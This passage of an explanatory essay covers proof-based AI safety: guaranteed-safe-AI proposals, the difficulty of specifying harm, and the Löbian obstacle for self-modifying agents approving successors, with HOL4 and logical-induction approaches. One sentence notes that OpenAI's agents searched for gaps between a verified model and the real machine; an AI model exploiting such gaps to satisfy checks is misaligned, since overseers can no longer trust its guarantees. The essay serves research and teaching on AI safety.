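Some researchers want to base AI safety on proofs of this kind. In 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed that powerful AI systems write programs together with proofs that the programs meet human requirements. People would then have to trust the proof checker but not the AI. In 2024 David Dalrymple and sixteen co-authors set out a related plan called "guaranteed safe AI". It combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on that world are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI system meets the specification in the model.

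The usual objection is that nobody has a specification of harm in the physical world. A formal specification for a household robot that must never injure anyone would have to define injury, and decide whether the robot is responsible if someone trips over it or if it fails to catch a falling child. Even with a perfect definition, the proof would need a model that predicts how people, pets and furniture respond to the robot. In Kang and Kim's terms, the definitions and the match with reality are both missing. Better AI provers would not supply either, and a proof checker cannot detect errors in them. Claude incorrectly defined a function that lists theorems, which is far simpler to define than injury.

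Against the ambition to prove that a general-purpose AI system will do no harm, this objection seems to me decisive for now.

It is a much weaker objection to narrower guarantees. "This write stays within the 800-byte buffer" is a precise requirement, and it concerns only a computer's memory. Engineers can also state precisely which network addresses a program may contact, how fast a robot arm may move, or how much insulin a pump may deliver in an hour. These limits prevent many kinds of harm without requiring a general definition of harm. Engineers can also build caution into a model of the world, for example by assuming that a person might be standing anywhere within the arm's reach.

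Narrow guarantees still depend on how well the model matches the machine, and a capable AI system may search for differences between them, as OpenAI's agents did. Kang and Kim therefore recommend designing any system that contains AI agents from the start so that engineers can prove it safe before anyone uses it. That approach suits sandboxes, access controls and operating systems, whose designers decide what the programs inside them can do.

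A checked proof is less useful when the harm comes through a channel the designers meant to leave open. A chatbot that gives someone dangerous medical advice is sending text to a user, as it is supposed to do, without breaking out of a sandbox or writing past the end of a buffer. To rule out such advice with a proof, someone would have to specify which sentences are harmful to which people.

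## Can a reasoning system trust a successor that uses the same logic?

So far, people have run the checker and decided what to do with its verdict. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a program, or *agent*, that would do both. The agent takes an action only if it can prove that the action is safe. One possible action is to build a successor that follows the same rule, but Löb's theorem usually prevents the agent from approving such a successor.

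The work came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studied how to keep very capable AI systems in line with human interests. The motive, according to MIRI's *New report* (2015), an announcement of a follow-up paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, is that an AI system that can improve itself may come to far surpass human intelligence, so its first version has to reason reliably about later ones.

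### A parent, a child and a valve

Suppose that a parent program controls a gas tank and could hand control to a child program. The child can do only one thing, which is to open a valve. Let S be the statement "opening the valve is safe". Both programs use the same consistent logic T, which includes Peano arithmetic. The child's code is:

```python
if find_proof("S"):
    open_valve()
```

The search goes through all possible proofs in T, one after another. If none of them proves S, the valve stays shut, which we assume is safe. Before starting the child, the parent has to prove in T that the child will do no harm. The obvious argument has three lines:

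1. If the child opens the valve, then T proves S.
2. If T proves S, then S is true.
3. So if the child opens the valve, opening it is safe.

By analyzing the child's code, the parent can prove line 1, that the child opens the valve only if T proves S. Line 2 is □S → S, which means that if T proves S, then S is true. By Löb's theorem, T proves line 2 only if T proves S. Line 3 says that if the child opens the valve, then S is true. The parent can't avoid the problem by proving line 3 another way, because the child opens the valve exactly when T proves S, which makes line 3 equivalent to line 2. The parent can therefore approve the child only if it could have proved S itself and opened the valve without the child.

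A time limit on the child's search removes the obstacle only in principle, because the parent would have to go through all the same candidate proofs itself.

A parent usually needs a child for situations that it cannot foresee. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, take from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff the "Vingean Principle", which requires that trust should not depend on predicting what the successor will do. The parent then needs line 2 for every action *b*:

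□Safe(b) → Safe(b)

If T proved this for every action, then by Löb's theorem T would prove every action safe, including releasing all the gas at once. So if a consistent logic can prove even one action unsafe, it cannot prove this general principle. Researchers call this problem the *Löbian obstacle*.

### Two simple repairs

We could relax the rule and let the parent act when T proves □S, even without a proof of S. The parent could then approve the child above. But a child with the relaxed rule would open the valve when T proves □S, so the parent could conclude only □□S, and T generally cannot derive □S from □□S. Each parent would therefore need a looser rule than its child.

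*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) gives another reason this repair fails. An agent may prove "A is true or T proves A" without proving either half. The relaxed rule lets the agent act if it proves either half, but not if it proves only the combined statement.

The other repair is to stop the agent from changing its own rule. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (2015), Fallenstein and Kumar give the example of an operating system that can replace itself but must never overwrite a certain file. Its designers could let it install any update that comes with a proof of safe behavior, as long as the update leaves the replacement mechanism and its proof checker unchanged. The designers have to establish only once that the checker is correct and its logic can be trusted. They do this from outside the system, so Löb's theorem does not stop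 them. The drawback is that the system can never improve its replacement mechanism.

### Successors with weaker logics

If the mechanism may change, the parent can use a stronger logic than the child. Suppose each logic in a series T₀, T₁, T₂, … proves that whatever the previous ones prove is true, like the ascending chains that Turing and Feferman studied. A parent that uses T₃ can approve a child that uses T₂, which can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. The program that uses T₀ cannot approve a successor of the same kind.

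Starting higher up allows more generations, but always a finite number. Suppose we combine all these logics into one, T_ω. A parent that uses T_ω can trust a child that uses any numbered logic, but not one that uses T_ω itself. The child's logic must therefore have a particular number, perhaps a million, and after a million more generations the last descendant cannot trust any successor. Extending the series further does not help, because every descending sequence of ordinals, the numbers that label these levels, is finite.

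Fallenstein and Kumar point out that the proof assistant Nuprl has a rule with the same structure. The rule lets users infer a statement from a proof that the statement is provable. Each use of the rule has a level, and the proof it relies on may use the rule only at lower levels. This restriction is acceptable within a single proof, but in a self-improving system it means every new version has a weaker logic than the last.

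### A bound with no fixed value

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff proposed a way to keep the same logic in every generation, which they called *parametric polymorphism*. The logic T has a symbol κ that stands for a whole number, but its axioms do not specify which one. T also has a weakened principle of trust in itself:

If κ > 0 and T proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

If φ is False, this becomes "if κ > 0, then T is consistent". Gödel's theorem allows T to prove this statement, as long as T does not prove that κ > 0.

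Induction on κ shows that the principle is safe to add. When κ is read as 0, the principle is trivially true because it makes no claim. If all of T's axioms are true when κ is read as some number *n*, then everything T proves is also true for *n*, so the principle is true when κ is read as *n* + 1. The principle is therefore true for every value of κ. This argument uses a notion of truth that T cannot define, so it has to be made outside T.

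Suppose the goal is to stay safe for κ steps. The child acts only when T proves that its action will keep the system safe for κ steps. From this the parent can infer only that the system will be safe for κ − 1 steps. But the parent has already used one step to build the child, so it needs only κ − 1 more. The child can apply the same reasoning to its own successor, and so can every successor after that.

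Since κ can be any whole number, a proof about κ steps covers every finite number of steps. The method works for requirements that apply at each step, such as never overwriting a file, but not for a requirement to finish a job eventually, because that sets no particular step by which the job must be done.

### An implementation in HOL4

Fallenstein and Kumar implemented a related method in the prover HOL4. They began with a copy of higher-order logic inside HOL4. Kumar and colleagues had already proved that everything the copy proves is true in a model made of sets. In that model even the number 0 is a set, so the theorem does not yet give the principle "if the copy proves φ, then φ". Fallenstein and Kumar therefore wrote about 1,800 lines of code that take a formula φ and produce a HOL4 proof that φ holds exactly when its counterpart in the model does.

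The resulting principle assumes an inaccessible cardinal, and proofs in the copy are not allowed to use that assumption. HOL4 can prove the principle even for a false φ, and that proof then shows that the copy never proves φ.

Repeating the construction leads back to descending trust. If the outer logic assumes *n* + 1 inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the last, then proofs in the copy may assume only *n*. Fallenstein and Kumar avoid the descent by making the number of cardinals a variable. In simplified notation, let L(t) mean that there are *t* such cardinals. Let Safe(t, v) mean that system *v*, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for *t* updates. The operating system installs an update *v* only if it comes with a proof of:

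for every t, L(t) → Safe(t, v)

Fallenstein and Kumar's theorem is that if this statement is provable, then

for every t, L(t + 1) → Safe(t, v).

To verify the first system, *v*₀, for *t* + 1 updates, we assume L(t + 1). Any update *v* that *v*₀ installs has the required proof, so Safe(t, v) holds by the theorem. If we have also verified how *v*₀ behaves before its first update, we can conclude Safe(t + 1, v₀). The theorem requires one more cardinal than the proof of *v* uses, but *v* has to be safe for one fewer update than *v*₀. Later versions can use the same theorem to approve successors with a different replacement mechanism.

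To conclude that the system is safe for any number of updates, we have to assume L(t) for every *t*. Fallenstein and Kumar note that this holds in a suitable model if there is a Mahlo cardinal, which is an inaccessible cardinal whose size equals the number of inaccessible cardinals below it. Assuming that a Mahlo cardinal exists is much stronger than assuming that one inaccessible cardinal exists, though set theorists often do so.

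The project did not build or verify a self-replacing system. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports that the implementation ran into difficulties that earlier theoretical work had not revealed, mainly because HOL statements can contain variables that stand for types. The next goal was to develop toy agents in HOL.

Fallenstein and Kumar also suggested a prover that could extend itself more freely than Milawa. Milawa accepts a new checker only if the original could prove everything the new one can. Their prover would instead require a proof that whatever the new checker accepts is true, so the new checker could prove more than the old one.

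### Probabilities instead of proofs

*Logical Induction* (2016) uses probabilities instead of proofs. Its algorithm, called a *logical inductor*, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them every day. Each probability acts as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. The algorithm sets prices so that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If it kept underpricing theorems that follow a recognizable pattern, a trader could keep profiting by buying their tickets. The prices therefore come to reflect the pattern, often long before anyone could prove the individual theorems.

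For any length we can compute, a logical inductor based on Peano arithmetic becomes almost certain that no proof of a contradiction is shorter than that length. But the probability it assigns to Con(PA), the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent, settles strictly between 0 and 1. The first belief is enough for practical decisions, because nobody will ever act on the result of an infinitely long search.

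The inductor also trusts its own later beliefs. Roughly, if S is any statement, then

P_now(S, given that P_later(S) > 0.95) ≥ 0.95.

This replaces □S → S, and it holds even if the inductor now assigns S a low probability. The principle has to be approximate because of self-referential statements. Let G be "my later probability for G will be below 50%". If the later probability is exactly 50%, then G is false, so an inductor that trusted its later beliefs exactly would be wrong. The theorem avoids this by replacing the sharp cutoff with a gradual one. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes this as access to later beliefs with limited precision. For statements like G, the inductor's probability approaches 50% so closely that no efficient trader can predict whether it will be above or below 50%.

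These guarantees apply in the long run, over infinite sequences of statements. *Logical Induction* proves that no computable function bounds how long an inductor takes to become confident of a theorem. An agent that relied on an inductor therefore could not tell whether it had thought long enough about one particular valve. The self-trust theorem also covers only the same algorithm at a later time, not a successor with a new design.

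Other proposals also weaken the notion of proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) discusses programs that estimate quantities using arguments weaker than proofs. Such a program might raise its estimate on learning that a good argument exists, even without access to the argument. The paper describes this as plausible because Löb's theorem does not seem to apply, but it does not prove that the approach works. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which game theorists and computer scientists use to model agents, become inconsistent when agents can form self-referential sentences. It offers two replacements that avoid the problem.

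### Agents that weigh expected results

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not show that a probabilistic agent would trust its successors. Demski and colleagues tried to fill this gap with what they call mathematical sketches. Their agents choose the option with the best expected result, and an agent "trusts" a successor if it does not prefer to modify it.

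The easiest case is an agent that decides in advance what it will do in every possible situation. Demski and colleagues assume that results depend only on the agent's outward behavior, not on how its program works. Any plan in which the agent rewrites itself then has a counterpart with the same behavior and no rewriting, so rewriting never helps. They admit that this case reveals little about trust, because a single calculation determines every action and no version of the agent has to rely on another.

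A more realistic result concerns an agent that makes each choice when the situation arises. The agent knows that its later choices will come from the same decision procedure, but not what they will be. The proof relies on the strong assumptions that a self-modification changes only one later choice and that the agent does not underestimate how good its best later choice will be. Demski and colleagues compare the second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They write that such theorems are still far from yielding significant practical advice.

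Even a perfect theorem of this kind would not show that the agent is safe. The proofs work for any goal, so an agent with harmful goals could trust its successors just as well.

### Does the obstacle matter for real AI systems?

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objected that AI's recent successes had come from abandoning logic for statistical learning. This is even more true of later systems. *Self-Improving AI* (2025) describes models that create their own training data, set themselves challenges and learn to judge their own performance. No step in that process requires a proof that the next version is safe, so Löb's theorem does not prevent it.

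Defenders of the research reply that logical agents were only a starting point. A commenter on LessWrong's announcement of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, concedes that the paper's value for building safe AI is "neither obvious nor certain". But the commenter argues that precisely stated problems are rare in this field, and that researchers learn more from working on one than from verbal argument. This is a reasonable case for doing some research of this kind, but it does not show that the obstacle will affect real systems.

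A stronger reply is that small risks add up over the many changes a self-improving system might make. Suppose each change has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the system's goals. After a million changes, the chance that its goals are still intact is only about 37%. To keep the total risk below 1%, the risk from each change would have to be about one in 100 million, and testing could hardly establish that. A proof might, but only if someone could formally define what it means for goals to stay intact, and nobody knows how to do that for a general-purpose AI system. Developers can also reduce the risk by testing versions between changes and going back to an earlier one when something goes wrong.

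The obstacle matters most for software that already relies on proofs, such as a verified checker that installs its own updates. For example, an AI agent could take over Breitner's job of updating con-leche and install a new version only if Lean accepted its correctness proof. Löb's theorem would be an obstacle only if the agent also had to prove, in Lean's own logic, that this rule is safe.
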